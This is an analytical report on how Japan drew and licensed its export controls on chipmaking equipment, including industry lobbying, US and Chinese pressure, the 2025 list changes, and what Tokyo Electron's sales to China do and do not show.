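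In one useful change, METI amended the draft to clarify that companies need not report transfers of published technology or basic research. CISTEC also asked for a circular explaining the whole process, because the rules covered the company's report but not the talks that followed. METI said it would keep considering the idea.

### The bulk licence changes of 2025

METI's new licences for chip-plant parts followed the model it had used for pumps and valves in 2021. Japan controls pressure gauges and parts for cross-flow filters because they could help make weapons of mass destruction. The subcommittee had concluded that these items posed little risk when a chip plant used them, and that METI had examined enough applications to judge this.

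On 31 January 2025 METI proposed letting exporters ship filter parts, but not complete filters, to chipmakers under the special general bulk licence, according to CISTEC. The subcommittee had recommended including destinations outside the international control regimes. The conditions were the same as those for pumps and valves.

Another proposal in the same package was for a bulk licence that would let companies explain defence products at trade exhibitions. CISTEC asked METI for this licence on 24 January, and METI published a draft containing such a licence one week later. CISTEC's letter was the third in a series, so officials had probably been working on the change before it arrived. The date of a published request may therefore be a poor guide to when companies first raised a problem or when METI agreed to solve it.

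The 2025 changes also tightened some licensing. METI's circular of 3 April moved certain goods and technologies from the general or special general bulk licence to the narrower specific one. The change took effect on 28 May, but METI let exporters use the old arrangements until 28 November. The transitional clause does not name the goods, so it does not show that chip equipment was among them. Still, METI was clearly willing to withdraw broader licences as well as grant them. The six-month transition gave exporters some predictability by allowing them time to adapt.

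### What exporters still wanted in June 2025

In its June 2025 paper, CISTEC credits METI with considerable progress on simplifying procedures but lists many older requests that the ministry had not met. Besides the single list of buyers, two complaints affect chip equipment.

Small groups of allied governments do not publish the export controls they agree on. The established international regimes do publish their lists, so a Japanese exporter can check whether METI has translated an entry accurately. Small differences in wording can make a control much more burdensome. For controls agreed in the smaller groups, Japanese companies can compare METI's text with that of another country with the technology, but only if that country acts before Japan. CISTEC doubted that diplomatic tact still justified the secrecy.

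CISTEC also objected to governments describing measures as their own when a small group of countries that hold the technology had agreed on them. It named no example, but METI's 2023 explanation of the 23 items had troubled it for a similar reason. An exporter that does not know what the countries agreed cannot tell whether its own government has gone further than the others.

The other complaint was about complexity. CISTEC counted 48 products that appear in more than one entry on Japan's control list, nearly a fifth of the total. At the end of 2022, the rules on goods alone were spread across seven ministerial ordinances and 25 official notices. Germany, by contrast, had simplified its export control rules from 52 chapters to 28. In 2024 the subcommittee told METI to consider industry's complaints, but as a matter for the medium to long term. CISTEC replied that some of the problems needed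 attention soon, and that the subcommittee had understood its requests too narrowly. Simpler rules would also help allied governments see whether Japan was carrying out what they had agreed.

### What licence data could reveal

The best test of METI's licensing would be its decisions on the 23 items. METI evidently keeps some count of licence applications, because its June 2024 slides list application numbers and refusals as a topic, but they give no figures for either. On licensing, the subcommittee reports only that exporters submitted about 90% of applications electronically in fiscal 2022, up from about 47% in fiscal 2014. Neither source gives approvals, refusals or processing times for chip equipment.

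Without figures for each destination, outsiders cannot tell whether METI approves most sales to China or how often it meets its 90-day target. They also cannot tell whether it treats legacy factories, allied plants and spare parts more favourably, as CISTEC asked. A toolmaker knows how its own applications fared, but not whether its competitors were treated the same way.

An approval rate alone would not show whether licensing is predictable. It would miss sales that companies may drop after METI discourages them in consultation, and applications they may never file because they expect a refusal. The 90-day target similarly leaves out time spent correcting documents. A fuller assessment would need to include how many applications companies withdrew and how long they waited from first contact to final decision.

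## Did the industry hold back tighter controls after 2023?

Japan's equipment makers did not stop METI from tightening its controls after 2023. In May 2025 the ministry added ten more groups of chipmaking equipment to its control list and tightened several of the original 23 entries. US officials had also asked Japan to restrict repairs to machines already in China, but the 2025 list changes contain no such restriction. Someone may have held Japan back on repairs, but the best-documented objections came from the Chinese government and Toyota, neither of which sells chipmaking equipment.

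### The revision of seven entries in 2024

On 26 April 2024 METI published a draft that changed the specifications of seven of the 23 items. These were one lithography entry, four deposition entries and two cleaning entries, according to CISTEC. METI had drawn on US specifications, and CISTEC concluded that the changes closed the gaps between the two countries' rules for these goods.

Aligning Japan's controls with the American ones would restrict more machines where Japan's entry had been narrower and free some where it had been broader. CISTEC did not say which way each of the seven changes went, so its account does not support calling the revision a concession to either industry or Washington.

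The entry for carbon hard masks shows why it is risky to guess. Whatever METI changed in that entry in 2024, it kept the 2023 thresholds for thickness and stress, which were still in the ordinance when the ministry rewrote the entry again in 2025.

The lithography entry matters most to Nikon. In April 2023 CISTEC had asked METI to limit the entry by overlay accuracy, arguing that this would be necessary for a later agreement in the international regime. Such a limit could only have removed machines from the list. US rules had used overlay to define controlled immersion scanners since October 2023, so a revision that closed the gap with them probably gave CISTEC what it wanted. However, CISTEC's summary mentions no overlay figure. If METI did add a limit, the wish to match the United States would explain it just as well as CISTEC's request does.

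The same draft added items unrelated to the 23, including scanning electron microscopes, quantum computers and technology for the newest type of transistor. METI said that several countries had already adopted the same measures, so companies would compete on fair terms. CISTEC saw these additions as the first case of like-minded countries acting together because Russia could block decisions in the Wassenaar Arrangement. METI's advisory subcommittee had published its recommendation for such joint action only two days before the draft, so officials must have prepared the draft while the subcommittee was still working.

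### What Washington, Beijing and Toyota wanted

During 2024 the United States pressed Japan to match the original US controls in full, above all by limiting Tokyo Electron's ability to repair restricted machines already in China. American companies were not allowed to do such repairs. Washington was also planning new measures on more types of equipment, high-bandwidth memory chips and particular Chinese companies, and it wanted Japan and the Netherlands to adopt matching ones. *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024), a Bloomberg report of 2 September, gives the fullest account of these talks and relies heavily on unnamed sources.

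Senior Chinese officials had repeatedly told their Japanese counterparts that Beijing would retaliate severely if Japan placed further limits on selling or servicing chip equipment. Toyota privately told officials in Tokyo that it feared China might respond by cutting off the minerals carmakers need. The fear had some basis, since China had suspended rare earth exports to Japan for a time in 2010, after a clash in disputed waters, and had restricted exports of gallium, germanium and graphite in 2023.

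Toyota has unusual influence on chip policy, partly because it invested in the plant that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was building in Kumamoto. Leonard and colleagues described Toyota's concerns as a major consideration for Japanese officials. American officials also took the problem seriously and were working with Japan to secure supplies of critical minerals.

This is the best evidence that a Japanese company affected the talks of 2024. The report says that Toyota warned of a risk, but it does not say whether Toyota asked the government to reject or postpone new controls, or which ministry it spoke to. When the reporters asked, a Toyota spokesperson said only that the company was always considering how best to procure what it needed.

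Even less is known about what the toolmakers wanted. Tokyo Electron declined to comment. Leonard and colleagues wrote that officials also had to consider the company's concerns, since new controls would affect it most, but did not say what those concerns were. Neither SEAJ nor any toolmaker, including Tokyo Electron, is known to have made a request to METI in 2024 about repairs or new equipment. The closest known request came in April 2023, when CISTEC asked METI to let companies keep supplying parts for machines they had already sold. Toolmakers presumably wanted to keep their repair business, and Toyota's warning served that interest without their having to speak publicly.

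American toolmakers lobbied more openly. They had suggested that Washington warn its allies that it might impose extra licensing requirements on their companies if those companies kept servicing Chinese customers that US firms could not serve. On 13 August two California Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, complained to the Commerce Department that unilateral controls were harming US companies. They urged the department to use every form of leverage to get allies to adopt similar controls, and said they would support tariffs on competing tools from allied countries if necessary.

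US companies and some lawmakers wanted the Biden administration to reach agreement with allies before introducing new controls, so Japanese reluctance could have slowed the American rule as well as the Japanese one. But a senior US official expected Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's planned resignation to make no difference, because Tokyo had built a consensus for the policy across its government.

### The lawmakers' letter

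On 15 October 2024 two members of the US House of Representatives, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Japan's ambassador in Washington, Shigeo Yamada. Moolenaar chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They objected to the flow of Japanese chip equipment to China and said that cooperation between governments remained the best answer, according to *US Lawmakers Urge Japan to Curb Export of Chip-Making Equipment to China* (Wu, 2024).

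If Japan did not act, they wrote, the United States could expand the foreign direct product rule so that any sophisticated machine made in Japan with American technology needed a US licence before going to China. It could also deny US chip subsidies to companies that sold advanced equipment there.

In their letter, the lawmakers addressed at some length the argument that export controls had hurt companies such as Tokyo Electron. They called it "not particularly persuasive," citing the sharp rise in toolmakers' share prices and billions in government subsidies. Someone had evidently been making the argument, though Wu does not say who. Tokyo Electron is an obvious candidate, since it was lobbying in Washington on export controls by early 2025.

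Two Taiwanese researchers offered Wu different explanations for Japan's hesitation. Su Tzu-yun thought Tokyo was unwilling to act because it had a trade deficit with China and China kept buying large quantities of Japanese equipment. Wang Shiow-wen thought Japan was waiting for the US election of 5 November and feared that China would retaliate by restricting rare earths, which would hurt carmakers as well as the chip industry. Both were outside observers, and neither claimed that toolmakers had lobbied METI.

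### The US rule of December 2024

The new controls that the United States announced on 2 December 2024 extended the foreign direct product rule to more chip equipment made abroad, but exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands. Leonard and colleagues had reported in September that the planned measures contained an exemption for allies, so it was not a last-minute concession.

This result was valuable to Japanese toolmakers and resembled the exemption for countries with similar controls that CISTEC had sought since January 2023. But such an exemption is hard to defend if the controls differ. Without new rules of its own, Japan would have let its companies sell equipment that their American competitors could not, which was the complaint behind the threats of that summer and autumn.

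METI published its draft on 31 January 2025, 60 days after the US announcement. The table compares this with the two earlier rounds.

| Preceding US rule | Japanese draft | In force in Japan | Days from US rule to draft | Days from draft to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | 31 March 2023 | 23 July 2023 | 175 | 114 |
| 17 October 2023 | 26 April 2024 | 8 September 2024 | 192 | 135 |
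| 2 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | 28 May 2025 | 60 | 117 |

Japan followed the United States much faster in 2025 than before. The new rules took about as long to go from draft to entry into force as those of 2023, although METI also had to change a cabinet order this time. If companies delayed the 2025 controls, they must have done so during the negotiations of 2024, before either government published anything.

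### What METI added in 2025

METI's slides on the changes, dated May 2025, describe ten additions to the list of chipmaking equipment and label every one a tightening.

| Process | Equipment added |
|---|---|
| Lithography | Devices that upgrade immersion scanners; imprint machines with an overlay of 4 nanometres or better |
| Pattern shaping | Machines that trim or reshape patterns printed with EUV |
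| Etching | Three kinds, including tools for making deep holes through the silicon |
| Deposition | Five kinds, including tools for molybdenum, ruthenium and dense carbon |
| Ion implantation | Plasma doping machines |
| Annealing | Machines that heat 300-millimetre wafers above 1,000°C for less than two milliseconds |
| Cleaning | Single-wafer cleaners that use supercritical carbon dioxide or sublimation drying |
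| Inspection and measurement | Tools that find defects of 21 nanometres or less on patterned wafers; tools that measure wafers to improve overlay |

The package also covered EUV masks, advanced computing chips and three kinds of chip design software. METI gave the same kind of reasons as in 2023, citing Japan's responsibility as a country that holds the technology, international coordination and the need to prevent military use.

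The entry on upgrades shows that officials were closely watching what happens to machines after a sale. It covers devices that bring an immersion scanner within the 2023 rule's resolution limit, improve its overlay to 2.4 nanometres or better, and raise the output of a controlled scanner by at least 1%. According to the accompanying circular, these scanners include ones that reach controlled performance only once the upgrade is fitted. CISTEC had proposed using overlay to narrow the controls, but METI used it here to define equipment that had not previously needed a licence under these entries.

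The new list comes closest to meeting the American request on servicing by requiring toolmakers to get a licence before improving an older scanner in China, but it does not restrict ordinary repairs. METI could limit repairs by refusing licences for parts, but, as CISTEC pointed out in June 2025, it has little legal power over an engineer's own work on a machine in China. Japan therefore left repairs unrestricted partly because of this legal limit, whatever Tokyo Electron may have wanted.

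#### A gap in the cleaning entry

The new cleaning entry reversed part of what exporters had gained in 2023, when METI limited its wet cleaning entry to machines that use silylation. Machines that protect fine structures by drying wafers with supercritical carbon dioxide or by sublimation now need a licence too. Carbon dioxide above its critical temperature and pressure has no boundary between liquid and gas, so it can leave the wafer without forming the curved surface that pulls structures together. In sublimation drying, a solid fills the gaps between structures and then turns directly into vapour.

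Machines that dry the wafer with isopropyl alcohol alone remain outside both entries. METI thus added controls on specific advanced techniques and did not return to the broad wording of its first draft. Screen and its competitors lost some freedom to export their most advanced machines but kept the main benefit of the 2023 definition.

#### Changes to existing entries

METI also revised six existing equipment entries or groups of entries. It labelled four of these changes as tightening, one as a clarification and one mainly as a loosening.

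The changes to dry etching are typical of the first group. The 2023 rule covered certain machines with gas valves that switch in less than 300 milliseconds and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately heated zones. METI changed these figures to 500 milliseconds and 10 zones, so less capable machines now need a licence. It also broadened the entries for several deposition tools by removing the condition that the machine must keep the wafer in a vacuum or inert gas.

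The loosening concerned carbon hard masks. METI raised the minimum thickness of the film from 100 nanometres to 2 micrometres and replaced the stress limit with a minimum density of 1.7 grams per cubic centimetre, so CISTEC's old question about whether "stress" meant compressive stress no longer mattered. But one of the new deposition entries covers machines that deposit carbon denser than 1.6 grams per cubic centimetre by chemical vapour deposition, whatever the film's thickness, so a machine that makes thin, dense films this way still needs a licence. The change mainly helps machines for less dense carbon, and the relief is smaller than METI's label implies.

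### What CISTEC asked for in March 2025

CISTEC filed its response on 1 March 2025, the day the comment period ended. It asked for clearer wording, easier licensing and time to adapt, but did not ask METI to drop any of the new equipment entries.

Several of CISTEC's points compared Japan's terms with the new American ones. It matched the three kinds of design software with entries in the US rule that took effect on 31 December 2024. For one kind, the United States required a licence only for exports to Macau and to a group of countries that includes China. For the other two, it required one only for certain named companies, all in mainland China. METI's draft required a licence for every destination and offered only the specific bulk licence, which CISTEC said would in practice mean individual licences everywhere. CISTEC asked METI to make easier licences available for the most trusted countries.

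American lawmakers had complained four months earlier that Japan was too lenient, yet in this case Japanese exporters could show that Japan's rules were stricter than the American ones. Both could be right, because Japan's list controls apply to every destination, while the United States aims many of its controls at particular countries and companies. If Japan matches the American list item by item, its firms can therefore face more restrictions than American firms when they trade with friendly countries, but fewer when they repair machines in China.

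CISTEC made a similar complaint about older products. The draft put ordinary masks and electron-beam mask writers under narrower bulk licences, although Japan had controlled the masks for at least 15 years without such limits and China had long made some itself. A mask writer takes many hours to draw one pattern, so a breakdown is costly and the customer needs parts at once. CISTEC warned that slower licensing would seriously harm users, toolmakers and service companies.

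One modest request states equipment makers' concerns almost directly. CISTEC wrote that their two notices to METI about parts used in chip plants contained nearly the same information about the same buyers, and it asked the ministry to merge the forms. Such requests fall far short of trying to block a control.

The final texts show limited success:

- CISTEC asked what range of frequencies METI meant by "high frequency" in entries on etching and ion implantation. The ordinance and circular give none.
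- It wanted METI to reword the mask entries so that one EUV pellicle could not fall under two of them. METI kept the draft wording.
- It asked METI to accept applications for individual licences before the start date where companies had already signed contracts. METI instead let exporters use the old bulk licences for a further six months.
- It asked METI to stop controlling technology for using computers that contain advanced chips, because the American supplier's documents could leave the United States without a licence. METI kept the control.

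The 2025 circular states that the new entry on EUV masks includes masks fitted with pellicles, a point that METI had left open in 2023. CISTEC wanted the same explanation for all masks, but METI applied it only to that entry.

*January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025), an introduction to a translation by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, noted that the draft tightened restrictions on testing and measurement equipment, design software, materials and chips. It also found the draft generally more specific than earlier controls about which exports it covered. Exporters had asked for specific rules since 2023, and the draft provided them, along with a longer list of controlled items.

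### Why is chip equipment missing from the new catch-all control?

On the same day as the equipment draft, METI published a draft on the catch-all control for conventional weapons. A company shipping unlisted goods to most countries, including China, must now check the intended use and the customer and decide for itself whether the goods could help develop or make weapons, rather than wait for METI to notify it. This duty applies only to goods under tariff codes that METI selected as a particular security concern.

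One respondent to the consultation wrote that chipmaking and inspection equipment was understood to be outside the change "as goods", and asked whether parts for such equipment were outside it too. METI replied that this depends on the tariff code. If a product's code is not on the list, the exporter does not have to check the use or the customer, and a part is covered only if its own code is listed.

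METI neither confirmed nor corrected the statement about chip equipment. It is very probably right, because the respondent was describing a central feature of the proposal and METI corrected other people's mistakes in the same document. Respondents and METI discussed goods including machine tools, integrated circuits, drones and measuring instruments, but no chipmaking machines. Oddly, a chip equipment maker might therefore have to check the customer before sending an integrated circuit as a spare part, but not before sending an unlisted machine that contains one.

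The omission does not affect the most advanced tools, which need a licence anyway. It helps companies that sell older equipment to Chinese factories, since they do not have to investigate whether the buyer also works for the armed forces. The same respondent illustrated how awkward that would be by asking what an exporter should do if it knew only that its goods would go into chip equipment. METI told the company to consult it about the individual case. The ministry can also still notify an exporter that a particular sale of unlisted equipment needs a licence.

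#### METI's reasons

METI has not explained why it left chip equipment out. When one respondent asked why it had picked a type of analytical instrument, it said that it had chosen the goods after discussions with other countries and in light of individual licence examinations. It told another respondent that the same category included items on an allied list of parts found in Russian weapons in Ukraine. METI did include machine tools, so it had no objection in principle to covering equipment that makes other things.

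There are at least three possible explanations for the omission. METI may have thought its separate list of chip equipment was sufficient, especially since it was about to extend that list. It may have seen little military risk in older tools, as it had before 2023. Or toolmakers may have privately asked for the omission. The respondent's wording suggests that someone had already explained the omission, so METI probably made the decision before the public consultation began. In the 105 published comments, no one asked METI to leave chip equipment out.

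Industry helped keep the control narrow overall. One response, which closely matches CISTEC's own published comments, said the system came out of dialogue with industry and kept the cases needing a licence to a minimum. Another respondent warmly thanked METI for limiting the duty to specified goods. These remarks are good evidence that industry influenced the general design, but they are not specifically about chip equipment.

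#### Requests for narrower rules and more time

As in 2023, METI narrowed the list when respondents showed that its wording went further than its purpose. Two respondents pointed out that the draft covered parts for ordinary aircraft but not the aircraft themselves, and METI limited the entry to parts for spacecraft and drones.

One company in the consultation also openly asked for a delay, which is rare in these records. It complained that it did not have enough time to separate the newly specified goods from everything else it sold. It said it would need at least a year to change its computer systems, and asked METI to abandon the planned June start or allow more time to prepare. METI replied that the company had misread the draft, which set the start at six months after promulgation, not in June, and did not offer the year. The company did not say what it makes, so it may have no connection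 with chip equipment.

Another anonymous respondent used this consultation to attack the chip equipment additions, which were in the other draft. The respondent urged Japan not to widen its controls, asked METI to approve every application with no military purpose and proposed a fast "green channel" for civilian buyers. The respondent also claimed that the restrictions broke World Trade Organization rules, as Chinese business groups had argued in 2023. METI's reply covered only the catch-all control, saying that exporters could ship without applying if there was no concern about military use. In other replies, METI argued that the change matched what allies already did and would have little effect on Japan's competitiveness.

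### Pressure from China in 2026

While METI left the 23-item rule unchanged from the start of 2026 to early November, China took several trade measures against Japanese companies.

In June 2026 Beijing placed 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist, citing national security and the need for closer oversight of dual-use goods (Hsiao 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*).

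In September China began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chipmaking chemical used to deposit thin films on wafers, to pay cash deposits of up to 99.2%. China called this a provisional anti-dumping measure and said Japanese exporters had harmed its domestic industry. The deposits apply to products from Shin-Etsu Chemical and Denal Silane, among others, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026), an Associated Press report. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, protested and said the government would respond appropriately to protect Japanese companies from unfair harm.

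The reports do not show that these measures were the retaliation Chinese officials had threatened in 2024. ABC News traces the strained relations to November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. It does not mention Japan's chip equipment controls, which METI had expanded six months before her remark.

The deposits make it harder for Japanese chemical companies to sell to China, while the June listings restrict what Japanese organisations can buy from it. The listings are therefore closer to what Toyota had feared, although Beijing gave a different reason for them.

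## What do sales to China show about how tightly the rules were drawn?

Tokyo Electron's annual sales to China almost doubled, from 527 billion yen in the year to March 2023 to 1,015 billion yen in the year to March 2025. US lawmakers treated growth like this as proof that the export controls left too much out. The figures show that Japan's rule did not cut its largest toolmaker off from China. They don't show how much the rule blocked, because they combine listed and unlisted equipment, and they are even weaker evidence of who kept the rule narrow.

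### Sales before and after July 2023

The table uses sales by customer location from Tokyo Electron's annual securities reports, *有価証券報告書* (2023) and *有価証券報告書* (2025). The last row is an estimate.

| Year to March | Total sales (billion yen) | Sales to China (billion yen) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,003.8 | 566.2 | 28.3% |
| 2023 | 2,209.0 | 527.4 | 23.9% |
| 2024 | 1,830.5 | 813.3 | 44.4% |
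| 2025 | 2,431.6 | 1,015.1 | 41.7% |
| 2026 | 2,443.5 | about 855 | about 35% |

The 2026 estimate combines the total in Envalith's summary of the results with a forecast from December 2025. In that forecast, reported by TrendForce, the company's finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, expected China's share to fall to about 35%. The figures include some equipment for making flat-panel displays. Without it, China's share in the year to March 2023 was 23.0%.

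Press reports put China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales near half in mid-2024, and the company's own figures are consistent with that. AllMind's transcript, *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, gives a share of 34.3% for January to March 2025, down 8.4 percentage points from the previous quarter, which implies 42.7% for October to December 2024. If total sales were similar in those two quarters, China bought about 504 billion yen of equipment in that half-year. That leaves about 511 billion yen for April to September 2024, or between 45% and 46% of sales, so the share in one of those quarters could easily have been close to half.

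The claim that the share fell below 30% in 2026 is less certain. Alpha Spread's *Tokyo Electron Ltd*, a summary of the company's earnings call for July to September 2024, mentions an expected fall to 30% the following year. By December 2025, Kawamoto expected about 35% for the year to March 2026 and said it was unclear whether the share would drop below 30% in the year to March 2027.

Less is clear about Screen. Quartr's *SCREEN Holdings (7735) Q3 2026 earnings summary* puts China at 39% of sales in results covering the last months of 2025. Screen also sells display and printing equipment, so the share for chip tools alone may differ. The figure neither confirms nor rules out reports that Screen's share was near half in mid-2024. Envalith reports that Screen's chip equipment sales fell by 6.5% in the year to March 2026, with lower sales to China and the United States and higher sales to Taiwan.

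Lasertec does not break down its sales by country in its *Business Report* (2026). Its total sales fell 8.3% to 230.5 billion yen in the year to June 2026 because it had received few orders the year before. New orders then more than doubled, from 105.2 billion to 237.5 billion yen, which Lasertec attributes to investment in artificial intelligence. Swings of this size make it hard to detect the effect of one country's export rule in a toolmaker's total sales.

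### The argument that rising sales prove the rules were too narrow

Critics can argue from rising sales to China that Japan's controls must have missed much of the equipment that mattered. Chinese chipmakers would have bought less if the controls had covered what they wanted, but they bought more. Critics can add that toolmakers had a strong motive to preserve those gaps.

In their October 2024 letter, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi used a version of this argument, citing toolmakers' rising share prices. Tokyo Electron's total shareholder return, including dividends, was 138% in the year to March 2024, compared with 41% for the broader Tokyo market. But the company's net profit fell by 23% that year, so investors were probably betting on future demand. The total return was then -46% in the year to March 2025, when sales to China reached their highest level in the table. Share prices are therefore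 a poor guide to how the controls affected business with China.

Moolenaar's House committee supported the argument with better figures in October 2025. It had investigated five leading toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from the United States, ASML from the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron from Japan. It found that Chinese buyers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China accounted for about 39% of their combined sales. The committee complained that differences between American, Japanese and Dutch rules let foreign companies supply Chinese firms that American companies could not supply. It did not claim that these sales were illegal, but it called for broader controls across all three countries.

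The committee was right that Chinese chipmakers could still buy a great deal of equipment, and such large legal sales are a reason to ask whether the controls met their purpose. But three of the five companies were American and were subject to the rules that the U.S. government wanted its allies to match. If growing sales show that a country's toolmakers weakened its controls, then American toolmakers must have weakened U.S. controls too.

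Tokyo Electron's growth was also less exceptional than it looks in yen. The company normally prices its equipment in yen, which weakened over the period. At average exchange rates of roughly 135 yen to the dollar in the year to March 2023 and 153 in the year to March 2025, its sales to China rose from about $3.9 billion to $6.6 billion, or about 70%, compared with 92% in yen. The committee's 66% covers calendar years, so it is not strictly comparable with the 70%, but the two figures do not suggest that Japan's rule left Tokyo Electron much freer to expand in China than its competitors.

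The starting year also matters. Tokyo Electron's sales to China fell by 7% in the year to March 2023, when the United States introduced its controls and Japan had none for most chip tools. They rose by 54% the following year, when Japan's rule took effect. The increase came from changes in demand unrelated to the rule, and those changes could have hidden any sales lost because of it.

### Why China's share can mislead

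China's share of sales depends on how much customers elsewhere buy. SEAJ (2026) gives an example in its world market figures, which cover equipment from all countries.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment sold to China | $49.55 billion | $49.31 billion | −0.5% |
| Equipment sold elsewhere | $67.59 billion | $85.75 billion | +27% |
| China's share | 42.3% | 36.5% | −5.8 points |

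China's share of sales fell in 2025 because sales elsewhere grew, above all in Taiwan, where they rose by 90%. Chinese buyers spent almost the same amount as in 2024, so the lower share does not show that controls had started to reduce sales to China.

The same effect worked in the opposite direction at Tokyo Electron in the year Japan's rule began. China's share of the company's sales rose 20.5 points, from 23.9% to 44.4%. Sales to China grew 286 billion yen, while sales to the rest of the world fell 664 billion. If sales to China had stayed at 527 billion yen and sales elsewhere had fallen as they did, China's share would still have risen to 34.1%. About half the increase therefore came from weak demand elsewhere.

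Much of that weakness came from two customers, Intel and TSMC. They bought 358 billion and 320 billion yen of equipment, respectively, in the year to March 2023. The following year, neither was listed among the customers that accounted for at least 10% of sales, so each spent less than 183 billion yen. Together they cut their purchases by at least 312 billion yen.

This also helps to interpret SEAJ's July 2023 forecast that sales of Japanese equipment would fall by 23% that fiscal year. Total sales at Tokyo Electron, the industry's largest company, did fall by 17%, but all of the decline came from outside China. Chinese demand softened the downturn for that company, at least.

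In the year to March 2025, sales to China rose by another 202 billion yen, or 25%, but China's share of sales fell by 2.7 percentage points because sales elsewhere grew faster.

The disputed fall below 30% could happen in the same way. Envalith gives Tokyo Electron's sales forecast for April to September 2026 as 1,570 billion yen, 33% more than a year earlier. If China accounted for 35% of sales in the earlier half-year, or about 413 billion yen, and Chinese customers bought the same amount in the later one, their share would drop to 26%. A share below 30% would therefore not be evidence of tighter Japanese controls unless the yen value of sales to China had also fallen.

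The estimate for the year to March 2026 suggests that sales to China did decline. Total sales were almost unchanged, so a fall in China's share to 35% would mean sales there dropped by about 160 billion yen, or 16%.

### Legacy chips

Most of the growth seems to have come from equipment that the rule was not meant to control. In AllMind's *TOELY Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, Tokyo Electron says China's share passed 40% in the year to March 2024 because Chinese customers invested heavily in mature chips throughout the year. Its securities report for the following year similarly cites investment in mature chips to make China more self-sufficient.

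Total sales to China can rise even when export controls work exactly as intended. Suppose that a quarter of Tokyo Electron's 527 billion yen of sales to China in the year to March 2023 came from machines that METI later listed, and that METI then refused every licence. That share is invented, because Tokyo Electron does not publish the real one. The company would have lost 132 billion yen of business, and its sales of unlisted machines would have had to roughly double, from 396 billion to 813 billion yen, to produce the next year's total. A boom in legacy factories could have caused an increase that large.

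The company's list of major customers fits this account. Samsung was the only customer to reach 10% of sales in the year to March 2024, but China accounted for 44%, so at least five customers must have shared the Chinese business, and probably many more. The company later spoke of "emerging customers" whose investment had peaked. A drive to make more chips in China would probably create a broad group of new factories, and newer companies are less likely to make the most advanced chips.

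Lasertec's MATRICS X712 is an example of how a toolmaker can serve this market. Introduced in the year to June 2026, it inspects masks for chips with design nodes of 90 to 250 nanometres and above. METI's entry on EUV mask inspection would not cover it. Lasertec's report does not mention sales of the machine to China, but the launch shows there is still enough demand for legacy equipment to justify new products.

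One reason to be cautious about the legacy explanation is that it comes mainly from the companies, which have an interest in describing their Chinese customers as makers of ordinary chips. Another is that a factory that buys equipment for mature production may later use some of it for more advanced chips. Critics who consider China's legacy industry a threat in itself see the explanation as confirmation that the controls were too narrow. They disagree with the purpose METI chose, and sales figures cannot resolve that disagreement.

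### Did Chinese customers buy early?

Chinese chipmakers had good reason to order equipment before governments tightened their rules further. The most direct sign that they did comes from Tokyo Electron, which said China's share of its sales fell in early 2025 partly because it had shipped some equipment in the last quarter of 2024 instead. New American and Japanese controls were on the way, so the timing suggests that customers wanted their machines before the rules changed, although the company did not give that as the reason for shipping early.

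A second clue in Tokyo Electron's accounts is that advance payments from customers rose from 103 billion yen in March 2022 to 289 billion in March 2023, before the first Japanese rule. Over the same year, the value of unfinished work on contracts expected to last more than a year rose from 172 billion to 364 billion yen. The company counted 241 billion yen of those advance payments as sales during the year to March 2024. A good part of its sales in the first year of the controls therefore came from customers who had made advance payments before April 2023, when METI's rule was still a draft.

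The accounts do not divide these amounts by country, so they may reflect Chinese customers rushing to order, customers everywhere waiting for machines after the pandemic's parts shortages, or both. Ordering early did not avoid the rule, since a listed machine that left Japan after 23 July 2023 needed a licence whatever the date of the contract.

If customers did buy early, sales should have fallen afterwards, and they probably did in the year to March 2026. But new factories that had finished equipping themselves would also have bought less, as would customers facing tighter controls, and it is impossible to tell these causes apart from total sales alone. Early buying would also mean that fear of future limits temporarily raised sales, so some of the growth that lawmakers cited would have been a reaction to the controls themselves.

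### What the companies reported

When toolmakers did link lost orders to export controls, they usually meant the American ones. In December 2025 Kawamoto said that US controls were reducing orders from China, according to TrendForce. Mark Dougherty, head of Tokyo Electron's American subsidiary, told Reuters in October 2025 that the industry's sales to China had started to fall that year, partly because of new regulations. He welcomed closer coordination between Washington and Tokyo, an unusual position for a company that supposedly benefits from the gap between their rules, though he may have been hoping for looser American rules as much as tighter Japanese ones.

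Tokyo Electron's 2025 securities report does not estimate sales lost to Japan's controls. It warns in general terms that security policies and unexpected regulatory changes could add costs or restrict its business. This is only weak evidence that the Japanese rule cost little, since companies often describe such risks vaguely.

In the same report, Tokyo Electron makes a rare acknowledgement of contact with officials. It says it monitors trade restrictions and holds discussions with policy authorities, industry associations and experts to spot risks early and respond to them. This confirms that the company talks to government about geopolitical risks, but the passage does not name METI or mention any request to change a rule.

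Stock Analysis's summaries of Screen's earnings calls mention that a major project in China was deferred in late 2025 and that the company was closely monitoring regulatory risks there. The summaries do not attribute the delay to export controls. A customer may postpone a factory because it cannot get a machine that needs an export licence, but also because it is short of money or already has enough capacity. Screen did not change its full-year forecast.

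#### Compliance and diversion

Tokyo Electron says it has a chief compliance officer, compliance checks at its main sites in Japan and abroad, and an internal channel for reporting suspected violations. It also tracks the standards and specifications each product must meet under different countries' laws. These descriptions do not show how well the systems work.

No confirmed breach of the 23-item rule by a Japanese toolmaker is publicly known. The income statements of Tokyo Electron's parent company for the years to March 2024 and March 2025 list no fine for an export violation, although a small one could be included in "other" expenses. Some machines may still have ended up where METI did not expect them, because an exporter can obey the rule and lose track of a machine that its customer resells.

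Toolmakers' figures are an especially poor guide to such diversion. If a dealer in another country sells a used Japanese machine to a Chinese factory, the sale does not appear in the manufacturer's accounts. If the manufacturer sells a machine to a customer in Singapore that secretly sends it on to China, the manufacturer records a sale outside China. Falling official sales to China could therefore make a control look more effective than it is.

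### What sales can and cannot measure

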